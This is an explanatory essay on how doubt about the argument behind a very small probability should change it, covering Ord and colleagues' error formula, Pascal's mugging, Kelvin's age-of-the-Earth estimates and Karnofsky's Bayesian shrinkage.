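# Discounting tiny probability estimates because the argument behind them may be wrong

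## Two kinds of tiny probability, and why doubt affects them differently

An estimate of a very small probability nearly always rests on an argument, because nobody can observe a billion trials of a rare catastrophe. Since the early 2000s, physicists, philosophers and risk analysts have asked how to account for the chance that the argument could be wrong. Two cases show why this is difficult.

In the first case, a team of engineers writes a safety report on a new machine. They calculate a one in a billion chance of a disaster that would kill a great many people, and they advise carrying on. In the second, a stranger tells a passer-by that handing over five dollars now will save an unimaginable number of lives. Most people would dismiss both the risk of disaster and the stranger's claim for what sounds like the same reason, that it isn't going to happen.

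### What a probability estimate is

A probability is a number from 0 to 1 for how likely something is. People use it both for a future that nobody can know and for facts that they haven't found out yet. The statistician David Spiegelhalter, writing in *Scientific American* in 2024, argued that any practical use of probability involves subjective judgments. In his example, audiences put the chance of heads at 50–50 for a coin that turns out to have two heads, so their figure depended on trusting the man who held it. *Why probability probably doesn’t exist* (2025), a reply on the blog of the statistician Andrew Gelman, objected only that the same is true of just about any area of mathematics, where people deduce things from a model, compare them with reality, and improve the model where the two disagree. A few tosses are enough to make that comparison for a coin, but there is hardly any data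 to make it for a one-in-a-billion disaster.

Stating a very small probability is a strong claim. In *Infinite Certainty*, the AI researcher and essayist Eliezer Yudkowsky reads 99.99% confidence as a claim that one could make 10,000 independent, equally confident statements and be wrong about once. Somebody could perhaps do that with statements like 2 + 2 = 4, but Yudkowsky doubts that anybody could with statements like "53 is a prime number". On the same reading, an engineer who is sure to one part in a billion could make a billion such statements and be wrong about once, which would take almost 32 years at one statement a second, day and night.

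Engineers work with probabilities this small. Under European aviation rules, as the training firm Sofema Aviation (2024) describes them, a failure is "extremely improbable" if its average probability is around one in a billion per flight hour or less. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains how such a number is derived. If a tenth of accidents were related to aircraft systems, those systems accounted for about four accidents per 10 million flying hours. The target for all systems together was set at less than one per 10 million hours. If a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that target, or one in a billion per hour. Both the tenth and the hundred are assumed round numbers.

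### Why a small probability does not settle the matter

Whether one in a billion is small enough depends on the stakes. The usual way to account for them is to calculate an expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Alan Hájek and Elizabeth Jackson's *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations* gives the example of a bet on a coin, where heads pays $10 and tails costs $1. The expected value of betting is (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −1), or $4.50, and refusing is worth nothing, so a person who cares only about the money should bet. Under standard decision theory, people should choose the option with the highest expected value. The theory measures value in "utility", which is how much an outcome matters to the person choosing, because a dollar may matter more to a poor person than to a rich one.

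A tiny probability can still matter if the possible harm is large enough, because expected harm is the probability multiplied by the size of the harm. An extra one-in-a-million chance of a house fire is hardly worth thinking about, but the same increase in the chance of a billion deaths is, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable*. That increase amounts to a thousand expected deaths.

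Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider started up at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, one group calculated that the chance of its destroying the Earth in ten years of running was below 2 in 100 million, and called the bound safe. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2003) calculated that this bound allowed up to 120 expected deaths. A second group's most conservative bound allowed up to 60,000. These figures were upper limits, and the true risk could have been far lower or zero. Kent complained that nobody seemed to have seriously asked how improbable a catastrophe must be before an experiment may go ahead.

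People also routinely act on tiny probabilities and consider it reasonable. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects examples. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flying hours, and pilots still plan for it before each take-off. The chance of a "planet killer" asteroid hitting Earth is perhaps one in a million to one in 10 million per century, and most people are glad that astronomers keep watch. The essay suggests that people shouldn't dismiss a risk of one in a million or more as far-fetched. One commenter would act even on a one-in-a-trillion chance if good observations supported it. On this view, the suspect probabilities are the ones somebody more or less made up.

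The engineers differ from the stranger in what they want done about the number, not in its size. A *reassuring estimate* is a tiny probability offered as a reason not to worry about a catastrophe. An *alarming estimate* is a small probability of enormous stakes offered as a reason to act. The same figure can be either. The asteroid odds are reassuring when a finance minister cites them to avoid paying for a telescope, and alarming when an astronomer cites them to get it funded.

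### Pascal's mugging

The stranger comes from a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, in which an unsupported claim of vast stakes seems to compel payment however unlikely it is. Yudkowsky (2007) published the first version in *Pascal's Mugging*. There the stranger threatens to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless he is given five dollars. (The arrows stand for a kind of repeated exponentiation. Even 3↑↑↑3, which is far smaller, has more digits than there are atoms in the known universe.) Multiplying that number by any probability that a person would ordinarily call tiny leaves it, for all practical purposes, as big as it was. Bostrom (2009), in the dialogue *Pascal's mugging*, uses numbers small enough for a reader to check. A mugger asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day to Pascal, and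 promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return, by magic. Pascal puts the chance that he will deliver at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The expected return is therefore 100 happy days, and Pascal, who has committed himself to maximising expected value, hands over the wallet. The name recalls Pascal's wager, the argument that one should bet on God because the reward would be infinite. Bostrom's mugger insists that his powers are finite, so Pascal can't blame the result on the strangeness of infinity.

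Yudkowsky expected most people to dismiss the mugger, and he would sooner have questioned his own grasp of rationality than paid. It bothered him that he couldn't say what rule people were following when they refused, and that an AI built to calculate probabilities and utilities would not have their instinct to refuse. Some philosophers accept that the calculation is right. Their position, called fanaticism, is that any probability, however small, can outweigh a sure good if the stakes are high enough.

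The version with an offer to save lives is also Yudkowsky's, from *Pascal's Muggle* (2013). There he regretted inventing the term "Pascal's mugging", because people had begun to use it for any charitable appeal with high stakes, whether or not the probability was low. An alarming estimate can also arise without magic. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), the mugger sits in a pub and wants a pint, and he argues from plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and the very slight chance that an everyday action will affect it.

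### Doubt about the argument

The engineers' one in a billion is the chance of disaster *if their argument is sound*. It leaves out the chance of argument error, meaning any flaw in the underlying theory, model or calculation that makes the estimate unreliable. Arguments go wrong far more often than once in a billion times. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg turned this observation into a formula. The essayist Scott Alexander (2010) illustrated it with an election in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*. In his example, a forecasting website's model gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning, and a reader knows nothing else about the race. Alexander argued that the reader should be a good deal less sure than that, because more than once in a billion times, a political scientist gets completely confused, a programmer leaves in a bug that ruins the results, or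 a member of staff puts the right numbers next to the wrong candidates.

An argument can fail even when its arithmetic is correct. Alexander's favourite example is a creationist calculation that the odds against a living cell assembling by chance are 10 to the power 4,478,296 to one. He was willing to believe the arithmetic. But the calculation gave the probability of parts falling together at random in one particular way, and the writer had mistaken this for the probability that life arose without God.

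Alexander argues that doubt about the election model should move the reader back toward their *prior*, the probability, or spread of probabilities, they would hold before hearing the argument. This is his reply to the objection that a faulty model could just as easily be too cautious, with the incumbent's true chance even closer to certainty. In a two-candidate race the reader knows nothing about, the prior is 50%. Only the model moved the reader away from 50%, so the less they trust it, the further back they should move. In a lottery where a billion people hold one ticket each, by contrast, Bob's one-in-a-billion chance of winning is already the prior. Suspecting that the draw is rigged doesn't change that chance, because there is no more reason to think it is rigged for Bob than for anyone else.

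The *fallback probability* is the probability of the event if the argument turns out to be unsound. It is written P(X | not A), where X is the event, A is the statement that the argument is sound, and the upright bar means "given". It is often close to the prior, but it can differ from it. For example, if an inspector finds that the engineers overlooked a way for their machine to explode, the probability of disaster may be well above what anyone would have guessed before there was a report.

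Human fallibility is a reason to doubt both the engineers and the stranger in the opening cases, but this doubt makes the engineers' tiny probability harder to ignore and the stranger's easier. The fallback probability of the engineers' disaster is very likely above one in a billion, since there is so much more room above that figure than below it. Doubting the engineers is therefore a reason to worry more. Doubting the stranger seems to be a reason to worry less, because only his word made the five dollars look important. Someone who stops trusting it is left with whatever they would have thought about any other person on the street. Even that person has some chance of repaying the money many times over, as Hájek and Jackson observe that a silent person in a stadium crowd might be a magician who repays wallets a quadrillionfold.

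Worse, the stranger can use the remark himself. When Bostrom's Pascal puts the chance of magic powers at one in a quadrillion, the mugger marvels at Pascal's confidence in his own ability to tell a liar from an honest man. The mugger has a point, because Pascal's figure, like the engineers', is a tiny probability that serves as a reason not to bother, and Pascal could be wrong about it. In Pascal's defence, his trust shrinks as the promise grows. Earlier in the dialogue he allows a one-in-a-thousand chance that the mugger would repay ten times the contents of the wallet, and rates the chance of 2,000 times much lower. He doesn't raise the harder question of whether his trust should shrink fast enough to offset the larger promise.

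People seriously make the mugger's move in arguments about charity. *Model Uncertainty, Pascalian Reasoning and Utilitarianism* (2011), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, sets out a typical exchange. One person has a model on which a billion-dollar project would lower the risk of human extinction, or of something comparably bad, by one in 100,000. With 10²⁵ years of healthy life at stake, the expected benefit is 100 billion years per dollar. A second person thinks the model is wrong. The first replies that plenty of smart people believe it, so surely it has at least a one-in-100,000 chance of being right. If the second person accepts this, the expected benefit is still a million years of healthy life per dollar, far more than any ordinary charity can offer.

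Here doubt about one's own judgement has become a reason to pay. The post's writer felt very uncomfortable with this reasoning and had trouble saying why. The best explanation given was that the same argument could support many projects, many of which conflict with one another. For example, one could argue in the same way that all charitable effort should go into the possibility that physicists will someday create new universes in a laboratory, full of creatures that can suffer. The argument would not even settle whether to help the physicists or stop them, since that depends on whether life in such a universe would be good or bad overall.

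## The formula for adding doubt about an argument to its estimate

In the exchange about charity, the first person multiplied the chance that the model was right by the chance that a project would work if the model was right. Ord and colleagues do the same with the engineers' one-in-a-billion estimate, then add a second term for the case in which the engineers are wrong. Because the engineers' estimate is so small, the second term makes up nearly all of the total.

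### Deriving the formula

Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. The engineers have calculated P(X | A), but anyone deciding whether to switch on the machine needs P(X), the probability of the catastrophe whether or not the argument is sound.

There are two ways for the catastrophe to happen, and they exclude each other. Either the argument is sound and the catastrophe happens anyway, or the argument is unsound and the catastrophe happens. To get the probability of the first, multiply the chance that the argument is sound by the chance of catastrophe in that case. The second works in the same way, and adding the two gives the formula:

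P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The formula follows from the axioms of probability and holds for any event X and any argument. P(not A) is the probability that the argument is wrong, and P(X | not A), the fallback probability, is the probability of X if the argument is wrong.

For the engineers' report, Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument looks very solid, with only a one in 1,000 chance of a flaw. They also suppose that a catastrophe would be unlikely even if the argument is flawed, and give it a probability of one in 1,000 in that case. The first term is then 10⁻⁹ × 0.999, or slightly less than one in a billion, and the second is 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the engineers' figure.

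In a hypothetical group of a billion machines, each with a report like this one, a million reports contain a flaw, and a thousand of the machines they cover cause a catastrophe. The other 999 million reports are sound, and their machines cause about one catastrophe in total. So all but about one of the catastrophes involve machines with flawed reports.

More precise engineering would therefore hardly change the answer. If the engineers refined their figure from one in a billion to one in a quadrillion, the total would still be about one in a million. Even a demonstration that the catastrophe is impossible would set P(X | A) to zero but leave the second term unchanged. But for everyday risks, the correction is too small to matter. Ord and colleagues point out that an error term big enough to double a risk of 0.001% would raise a risk of 10% only to 10.001%.

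The formula's weak point is the fallback probability, which Ord and colleagues admit is usually even harder to estimate than the chance of a flaw. The risk left by the engineers' report is about one in a billion if the fallback probability is zero, and about one in 1,000 if it is one. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) assumes the upper end of such a range. It takes a one-in-10 or one-in-100 chance that a particle collider's safety assessment is in error, and concludes that this chance makes up most of the upper limit on the risk. That is correct for an upper limit, but using it as an estimate would mean assuming that any mistake in the assessment leads to the Earth's destruction, when most mistakes in a safety report don't change how safe the machine is.

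One could also avoid inventing a fallback probability. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, recommends giving two numbers where evidence is thin. "Belief" is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and "plausibility" is one minus the strength of the evidence against it. In his example, a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. That gives 80% belief in the colonel's guilt but no belief in his innocence, because the unreliable 20% carries no information either way. By the same method, a 99.9% reliable report that puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion gives a belief of about one in a billion and a plausibility of about one in 1,000. These match the two ends of the range above.

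Reporting both numbers is more candid than choosing one value and hiding that it is a guess. But someone still has to decide whether to switch on the machine, and a range that spans a factor of a million is too wide to base that decision on. The method is even less useful for judging the stranger's offer to save lives. If he is 1% reliable, his story gets 1% belief and 100% plausibility until someone adds separate evidence against it. Most people think they have plenty of such evidence, which goes into the fallback probability in the formula.

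### Theory, model and calculation

The other uncertain number is P(A), the chance that the argument is sound. Risk analysts commonly separate doubt about a model from doubt about its parameters, the numbers they feed into it. Ord and colleagues consider this distinction too crude because it overlooks calculation errors and flaws in the scientific theory behind the model. They ask instead whether the theory and the model are each adequate and whether the calculations are correct.

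When someone estimates the chance that a particular asteroid will hit the Earth, the theory is Newton's or Einstein's account of gravity. The model applies that theory to this case by specifying the positions, speeds and masses of the bodies involved and choosing what to leave out, such as the other planets or the asteroid's inner structure. The calculations then derive a probability from the model. "Adequate" means good enough to predict what matters at the precision required. Newton's mechanics is adequate for many purposes even though it is not exactly true, but it fails for the electrons in an atom.

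The argument is sound only if it passes on all three counts, so its chance of being sound is a product:

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

Here T, M and C stand for an adequate theory, an adequate model and correct calculations. The model's chance of being adequate depends on whether the theory is, since a model built on a bad theory is likely to be bad too. Ord and colleagues treat the calculations as independent of both, because whether a sum is right doesn't depend on the assumptions behind it. If the theory is 99.9% likely to be adequate, the model 99% likely to be adequate, and the calculations 99% likely to be correct, the argument is about 97.9% likely to be sound. Its chance of a flaw is then about 2%, or 20 times the figure in the engineers' example.

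NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a very simple calculation error. Software from Lockheed Martin used imperial units where NASA's software expected metric ones. Ord and colleagues illustrate a failure of theory with the Victorian physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, who estimated the age of the Earth from the rate at which it was losing heat. They give his estimate as 20 to 40 million years, but the true age is about 4.5 billion. On their account, Kelvin left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had yet discovered. The same omission today would be a failure of the model rather than the theory.

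*Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (American Scientist, 2007) shows that this usual story about Kelvin is wrong, because including radioactivity would hardly have changed his answer. Kelvin assumed the Earth was a solid ball that started at about 3,900°C and cooled by conduction. As the cooled outer layer of such a ball thickens, the temperature rises less steeply with depth. Kelvin used a measured rise of about 36°C per kilometre to calculate how long the Earth had been cooling. In 100 million years, conduction can draw heat from only the outermost 100 kilometres or so, so radioactive heat from deeper down would not have reached the surface.

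John Perry, a former assistant of Kelvin's, found the real mistake in 1894. He suggested that the Earth's interior could flow very slowly and carry heat up to a thin solid lid. This would keep the temperature gradient near the surface steep for far longer. With a lid 50 kilometres thick, the same measurements fit any age up to 2 or 3 billion years. Stevenson (2010), in *A broader picture of Rutherford's geophysicists*, agrees that Kelvin's primary error was ignoring every way for heat to escape except conduction.

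Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age was therefore mainly a failure of the model. His theory of how heat moves through a solid was sound, but the Earth does not behave like a solid over such long periods. His estimate of the Sun's age was a failure of theory. He calculated that the Sun could have shone at its present rate for no more than 100 million years, because gravity was the only plausible source of its energy known at the time. He did not know about nuclear fusion, which powers the Sun.

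The correction makes Kelvin a better example of argument error in general. His early estimate ran from 24 million to 400 million years because he allowed for uncertainty in his measurements. The true age is more than ten times the top of that range. Better measurements would not have fixed this, since his method gives at most 96 million years even with today's values. Perry wrote in *Nature* that it was hopeless to expect an error in Kelvin's calculation, and looked for one in the assumptions instead.

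### When doubt raises an estimate and when it lowers it

Because P(A) and P(not A) add up to one, the formula can also take this form:

P(X) = P(X | A) + P(not A) × [P(X | not A) − P(X | A)]

Doubt moves the estimate part of the way toward the fallback probability, and the chance of a flaw determines how far. Doubt therefore raises the estimate if the fallback is higher, and lowers it only if the fallback is lower.

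This answers the objection that a flawed report could just as easily have overstated the danger. Ord and colleagues accept that objection for estimates in general, but not for extremely low ones, because almost any fallback probability will be higher. (Their preprint misprints P(X | not A) as P(X | A) here.) The same reasoning lowers extremely high estimates, as in the election example.

In *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, Alexander calls the model's figure the internal level of confidence and the reader's own figure, after allowing for flaws in the model, the external level. He uses an example to show that possible errors in both directions need not cancel. If a hallucinating person announced that an angel had given the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning, a listener who had put the chance at 50% would stay there, and would not adopt the new figure on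 the grounds that it is as likely to be too low as too high.

Alexander also gives a limit on how far a reassuring argument can lower a probability. Some commenters had put the chance that a particle collider would destroy the world at figures like one in 10²⁵, based on a single argument. Alexander thought it presumptuous to be more than 99% sure that the argument was flawless. Someone who is 99% sure should keep at least 1% of the probability they would assign without the argument, so it can divide their probability by a hundred at most, however small its own estimate is.

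An alarming estimate has a similar limit, and this time it works against the doubter. Suppose that somebody argues that a donation has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe. A sceptic thinks the argument only 1% likely to be sound. If it is unsound, the sceptic puts the chance at one in a quadrillion, which is about as close to nothing as anyone could ask. The formula gives:

P(X) = (10⁻⁶ × 0.01) + (10⁻¹⁵ × 0.99) ≈ 10⁻⁸

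The sceptic, who is 99% sure that the argument is worthless, has cut the estimate from one in a million to one in 100 million. A lower fallback estimate would barely reduce it further, because nearly all of the remaining probability comes from the 1% chance that the argument is sound.

Larger stakes can cancel out this reduction. If the catastrophe would kill a billion people, the original estimate implied an expected loss of a thousand lives, and the sceptic has reduced that to ten. The other person can bring the figure back to a thousand by saying that the catastrophe would kill 100 billion people, counting future generations. To prevent this, the sceptic must trust the argument less as the claimed death toll grows, but the formula doesn't require that.

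The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell has defended this kind of reasoning, arguing that "even just a 1% chance of extremely high stakes" is enough to make the expected stakes high. One of the claims in dispute is the "time of perils" hypothesis that the risk of human extinction is high now but will soon fall and stay low for a very long time. If this is true, getting through the present century would be enormously valuable. Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, objects to the 1%. Thorstad would give a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to an invented "time of carols" hypothesis, on which everybody in the future will have to listen to endless Christmas carols. Countless claims about the distant future can't be true together, so most of them must have tiny probabilities, and it takes evidence to justify giving one as much as 1%.

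Yetter-Chappell answered that the 1% was only an illustration, and that showing a hypothesis to be unproven doesn't show that it is negligible. That is correct as arithmetic, and the sceptic's one in 100 million is an example. But the arithmetic doesn't supply the 1%, and Thorstad is right that people often put it in without saying where it came from. Sceptics have to justify their numbers too. Anyone who concluded that the time of perils had a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ would have to allow for the chance that the reasoning behind this reassuring estimate was wrong.

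Thorstad adds that each small probability an argument relies on makes its conclusion less likely. If a conclusion needs two independent claims to be true and each has a 1% chance, its probability falls by a factor of 10,000. With a dozen such claims, it falls by a factor of 10^24. Some estimates of the future population are large enough to offset that reduction, but adding more such claims would eventually outweigh them.

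### Why lotteries are different

People do sometimes know very small probabilities with confidence. Ord and colleagues repeat Yudkowsky's remark that nobody could run a lottery if it were impossible to predict probabilities below one in a million. The formula shows why doubt about the argument doesn't change the estimate in this case. Bob's chance in the billion-ticket lottery is still one in a billion if we suspect the draw is rigged, so the fallback probability equals the estimate. The bracket in the second form of the formula is therefore zero, and the probability of a flaw doesn't affect the result.

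This works because exactly one ticket wins, so the chances of all the tickets must add up to one. A mistake can raise one ticket's chance only by lowering the chances of others. Other questions, such as whether a machine will explode, don't have this constraint, because the chance of an explosion doesn't have to be one of a billion equal shares.

Even the lottery estimate could be wrong, as Alexander notes in a footnote. Bob's one in a billion chance of winning assumes that only one ticket wins, but the lottery commissioner might decide that everyone is a winner and split the jackpot a billion ways. Alexander thinks the chance of this is probably more than one in a billion. If so, and if a share of the jackpot counts as winning, most of Bob's probability of winning comes from the commissioner's possible decision rather than from the draw.

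### Whether any argument could be good enough

Any argument could be flawed, so it may seem that no argument could ever justify switching on a dangerous machine. Making the argument more careful doesn't solve this problem. Engineers can allow for errors in parts of their reasoning, but allowing for errors in the whole of it would require a further argument, which could also be wrong.

Ord and colleagues reply that a second, independent argument can reduce the gap but not eliminate it. Suppose two teams independently estimate the risk at one in a billion, and each team's argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed. The chance that both are flawed is one in a million. With the same fallback probability of one in 1,000, the second term drops from one in a million to one in a billion, and the total risk is about two in a billion. At some point the remaining doubt is small enough, given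 the stakes, that it is reasonable to go ahead.

This depends on the arguments being independent. If the second argument fails in a tenth of the cases where the first one does, perhaps because both teams trusted the same textbook, the error term drops only to one in 10 million, which is a hundred times higher than with full independence. Agreement between the two teams would not by itself show whether their arguments were independent.

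Independence makes it less likely that two calculations will both be wrong and still agree, but it can't rule this out, as Kelvin's case shows. His estimates of the ages of the Sun and the Earth roughly agreed, and American Scientist suggests that this undoubtedly strengthened his confidence. Both were far too low, but for different reasons. The Sun had a source of energy that was unknown at the time, and the Earth's interior flowed.

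Ord and colleagues suggest several ways to get closer to independence. Researchers can have other people repeat the calculations, or make a new estimate using different theories and models. They can also set up two teams that criticise each other's work, one trying to judge the risk objectively and the other trying to show that the danger is real. Ord and colleagues think such methods could often reduce the chance of error by several orders of magnitude. They don't demonstrate this, and the figure is optimistic because the two teams may have had the same education and could make the same mistakes.

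### Dropping a pencil

Another worry is that the formula would rule out every action. Any proof that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world might contain a flaw, and the world is very valuable, so perhaps nobody should ever drop a pencil.

Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world as dropping it. The expected losses from the two choices therefore balance. The decision depends on how much dropping the pencil changes the probability of catastrophe, and there is no reason to think that it changes that probability at all.

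However, the balance has to be almost exact. With about 8 billion people alive, a one-in-a-trillion difference in the chance of everyone dying between dropping a pencil and not dropping it would amount to 0.008 expected deaths, which would far outweigh most reasons for dropping it. Nobody can measure a difference that small. The case for treating it as zero is that someone who has no idea which choice is riskier has no grounds for counting the difference in favor of either.

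In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, Hansson (2005) asks when somebody really has no idea, focusing on nanotechnology, where people argue from what *could* happen without any probabilities. People can invent such arguments without limit. Almost any action could start a quarrel that eventually leads to a war, but so could almost any other action, and Hansson would leave possibilities like that out of most decisions.

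Hansson proposes two tests. The first is whether the same act could just as plausibly have an opposite effect that matters at least as much. For example, tiny drug-carrying devices might prove poisonous after years of use, but they might also cure diseases better than existing treatments. The second is whether the bad outcome is just as plausible without the act. Some critics feared that nanotechnology would widen the gap between rich and poor. Hansson answers that any useful new technology might do so, including the ones that would get the funding instead.

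The pencil fails the second test because the end of the world is no less plausible if the pencil stays in the hand. Hansson also gives a case that passes. A visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. There is no reason to believe that the pistol is loaded, but he should still listen to anyone who warns him that it might be. A loaded pistol would kill him only if he pulled the trigger, and he gives up almost nothing by putting it down.

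The engineers' machine is more like the pistol than the pencil if somebody can describe how running it might cause a disaster and nobody can describe how leaving it off might. Its defenders would then have to find a benefit of comparable size or show that the proposed mechanism doesn't work, rather than just assert that the possibilities cancel. Hansson also warns against looking for cancelling possibilities only when they favour a view one already holds, which people who have just built a machine may well be tempted to do.

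The stranger is a harder case because someone has at least claimed that refusing him will lead to deaths, while nobody has claimed that paying him will. People who would ignore the pencil can disagree about whether an unsupported claim is strong enough evidence to upset the balance between those two possibilities.

### Doubting the formula itself

The formula appears in a paper, and papers contain mistakes. Ord and colleagues raise this against themselves. Suppose, very pessimistically, that there is a 90% chance that their reasoning is wrong and that people should take safety reports at face value. The engineers' risk is then one in a billion with 90% probability and one in a million with 10% probability:

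(0.9 × 10⁻⁹) + (0.1 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 10⁻⁷

The result is one in 10 million, still a hundred times the engineers' figure. Ord and colleagues conclude that even serious doubt about their method should not change the estimate it gives by more than a factor of ten. That holds for a reader who gives the method at least a 10% chance of being right. A reader who gave it one chance in 1,000 would end up at about two in a billion, close to the engineers' figure.

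This defence works because most of the average of a large number and a small one comes from the large one. Anyone whose argument involves a large number can use the same defence, including the stranger. He can admit a 90% chance that his story is nonsense, lose nine-tenths of an astronomical sum, and still ask for the five dollars. Ord and colleagues have an advantage over him, because their main premise is easier to check than his claim to have magic powers. They say that careful arguments sometimes contain serious mistakes, and people can count those mistakes.

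## Why an unreliable claim of vast stakes may deserve almost no weight

If the chance that the stranger is telling the truth stays fixed, he can make up for it, however small it is, by promising more lives. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, which rates charities by how much good they do per dollar, argued against using a fixed chance to allow for doubt. He thought a bigger claim with no more evidence deserves less weight than a smaller one, and that a claim as big as the stranger's deserves almost none.

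### Shrinking an estimate towards the prior

Karnofsky was answering donors who estimated each charity's expected value, often from guesses, and gave to the one with the highest estimate. They knew the estimates were rough, but thought an estimate was fair to use if it was as likely to be too low as too high. Karnofsky replied that they were leaving out their prior, meaning what they already knew about how much good an action usually does.

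People allow for a prior when they read reviews. A restaurant that averages 4.75 stars over 200 reviews is probably better than one with 5 stars from three reviews. BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, adds ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score to each beer's real ones. That average was 3.66 when Karnofsky wrote. With this formula, the restaurant with three reviews would score 3.97 and the one with 200 would score 4.70. This adjustment, called *shrinkage*, moves an estimate towards the prior, and moves it further the less reliable the estimate is.

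Charities don't come with a count of reviews, so Karnofsky used normal distributions, or bell curves. The width of a bell curve is its standard deviation, and about two-thirds of values lie within one standard deviation of the average. He set the scale so that the prior for the value of an action has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Now somebody estimates that a particular action is worth X, and the error in that estimate has a standard deviation of s. For each possible true value v, Bayes' theorem multiplies how plausible v was beforehand by how likely it would have been to produce the estimate:

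exp(−v²/2) × exp(−(X − v)²/2s²)

The product is another bell curve, so its average is at its peak. At the peak, the pull towards 0 balances the pull towards X, which means that v = (X − v)/s². Solving for v gives the adjusted value:

v = X/(s² + 1)

A precise estimate has a small s, so the adjustment barely changes it. For the mugger, Karnofsky assumed an estimate so rough that the right answer could easily be 0 or 2X, and set s equal to X. The adjusted value is then X/(X² + 1). A claim of 1 is adjusted to 0.5, a claim of 10 to 10/101, or about 0.099, and a claim of 1,000 to about 0.001. Above X = 1, the adjusted value falls as the claim grows. This matched Karnofsky's intuition that a threat to harm one person should carry more weight than a threat to harm 100.

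A fixed discount, by contrast, gives larger claims more weight. Someone who assigns every claim a one-in-10,000 chance of being right would value a claim of 1,000 at 0.1 and a claim of a million at 100.

Kaas (2013), in *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, gives an example that doesn't assume bell curves. A donor thinks that research on "metawidgets" has about a 50% chance of being worth nothing, a 50% chance of being worth 1, and a one-in-10,000 chance of being worth 100. Its expected value is 0.51, of which the chance of being worth 100 contributes 0.01. The donor then sees an analysis that is right half the time and otherwise picks one of the three values at random. It gives the answer 100. That answer is four times as likely if the true value is 100 as if it is 0 or 1, so the contribution from that possibility rises to 0.04. The expected value is now about 0.54,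 so the donor should hardly react to the analysis.

### Thin tails and growing errors

Karnofsky's result needs the error to grow along with the claim. The table compares his assumption with an error that stays at 1.

| Claimed value | Adjusted value if the error stays at 1 | Adjusted value if the error equals the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.099 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.001 |

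It is reasonable to assume that the stranger's error grows with the number he claims, because he offers only his word, and adding zeros adds no evidence. The assumption is less reasonable for someone who has measured something. Karnofsky also puts more weight on conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis support, which is consistent with the formula. If 100 independent analyses each estimate a value of 10 with an error of 10, their combined error is only 1, and the adjusted value rises from 0.099 to 5.

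A true value of 5, as in the table, would be five standard deviations from both the prior and the estimate, which makes it very unlikely under either. One of Karnofsky's charts showed this case, and Yudkowsky objected in a comment that the prior and the estimate could not both be right. He thought that anyone in that position should admit to being confused rather than settle for the midpoint. The objection doesn't affect the mugger's case, where the estimate is so vague that it is compatible with almost any value.

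The result also needs a prior with thin tails, in which extreme values lose probability very fast. In Karnofsky's prior, a value of 10 is e⁻⁵⁰ (about 2 in 10²²) times as plausible as a value of 0, so the prior all but rules out the large value before the mugger makes his claim. The rough estimate then adds almost no evidence for the large value. Kaas calculates that the estimate is only 1.65 times as likely to come from a true value of X as from a true value of 0.

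In a *fat tail*, probability falls slowly as values become more extreme, so extreme values still matter to the average. Suppose every action is worth at least 1, and the chance that an action is worth at least X is 1/√X. Then one action in ten is worth 100 or more, and one in 1,000 is worth a million or more. Someone claims that an action is worth X, and the claim has the same rough error as before.

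Before the claim, the chance that the true value lay between X and 2X was about 0.29/√X. The claim can't have reduced that chance by much, because it is at most 1.65 times as likely on one value between 0 and 2X as on another. Afterwards the chance is still at least 0.17/√X. Multiplying this by a value of at least X gives:

adjusted value ≥ 0.17 × √X

A claim of 100 is now worth at least 1.7, a claim of 10,000 at least 17, and a claim of a million at least 170. The mugger therefore does better by claiming a bigger number.

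The result depends on whether the prior's tail, meaning the chance of a value of at least X, falls faster than 1/X. If it does, very large values add less and less to the average. With a chance of 1/X^1.5, for example, values around 10,000 add only about 0.01. Karnofsky accepted that this was the crucial question, and thought that any prior whose tail doesn't fall that fast would have strange implications. The prior in the earlier example does have them, because its average is infinite before anybody has claimed anything.

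### Whether the argument defeats charities that work against extinction

Kaas argues that the formula justifies dismissing the mugger but not charities that try to prevent human extinction, although they also claim enormous stakes on uncertain evidence. Kaas's reason is that only an extreme prior could shrink the charities' estimates far enough, and nobody has good grounds for one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) paid for the essay and had an interest in its conclusion because it works on the risk of extinction from AI, but the essay's main arguments are easy to check.

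One problem with a thin-tailed prior is that it would have led to false predictions. The researcher Carl Shulman pointed out that vaccination in poor countries saves lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical lifesaving spending in rich ones. A normal prior gives a charity a chance of one in tens of thousands of being more than four standard deviations above the mean, and one in hundreds of billions of being more than seven above. So there are already charities that such a prior would make almost impossible.

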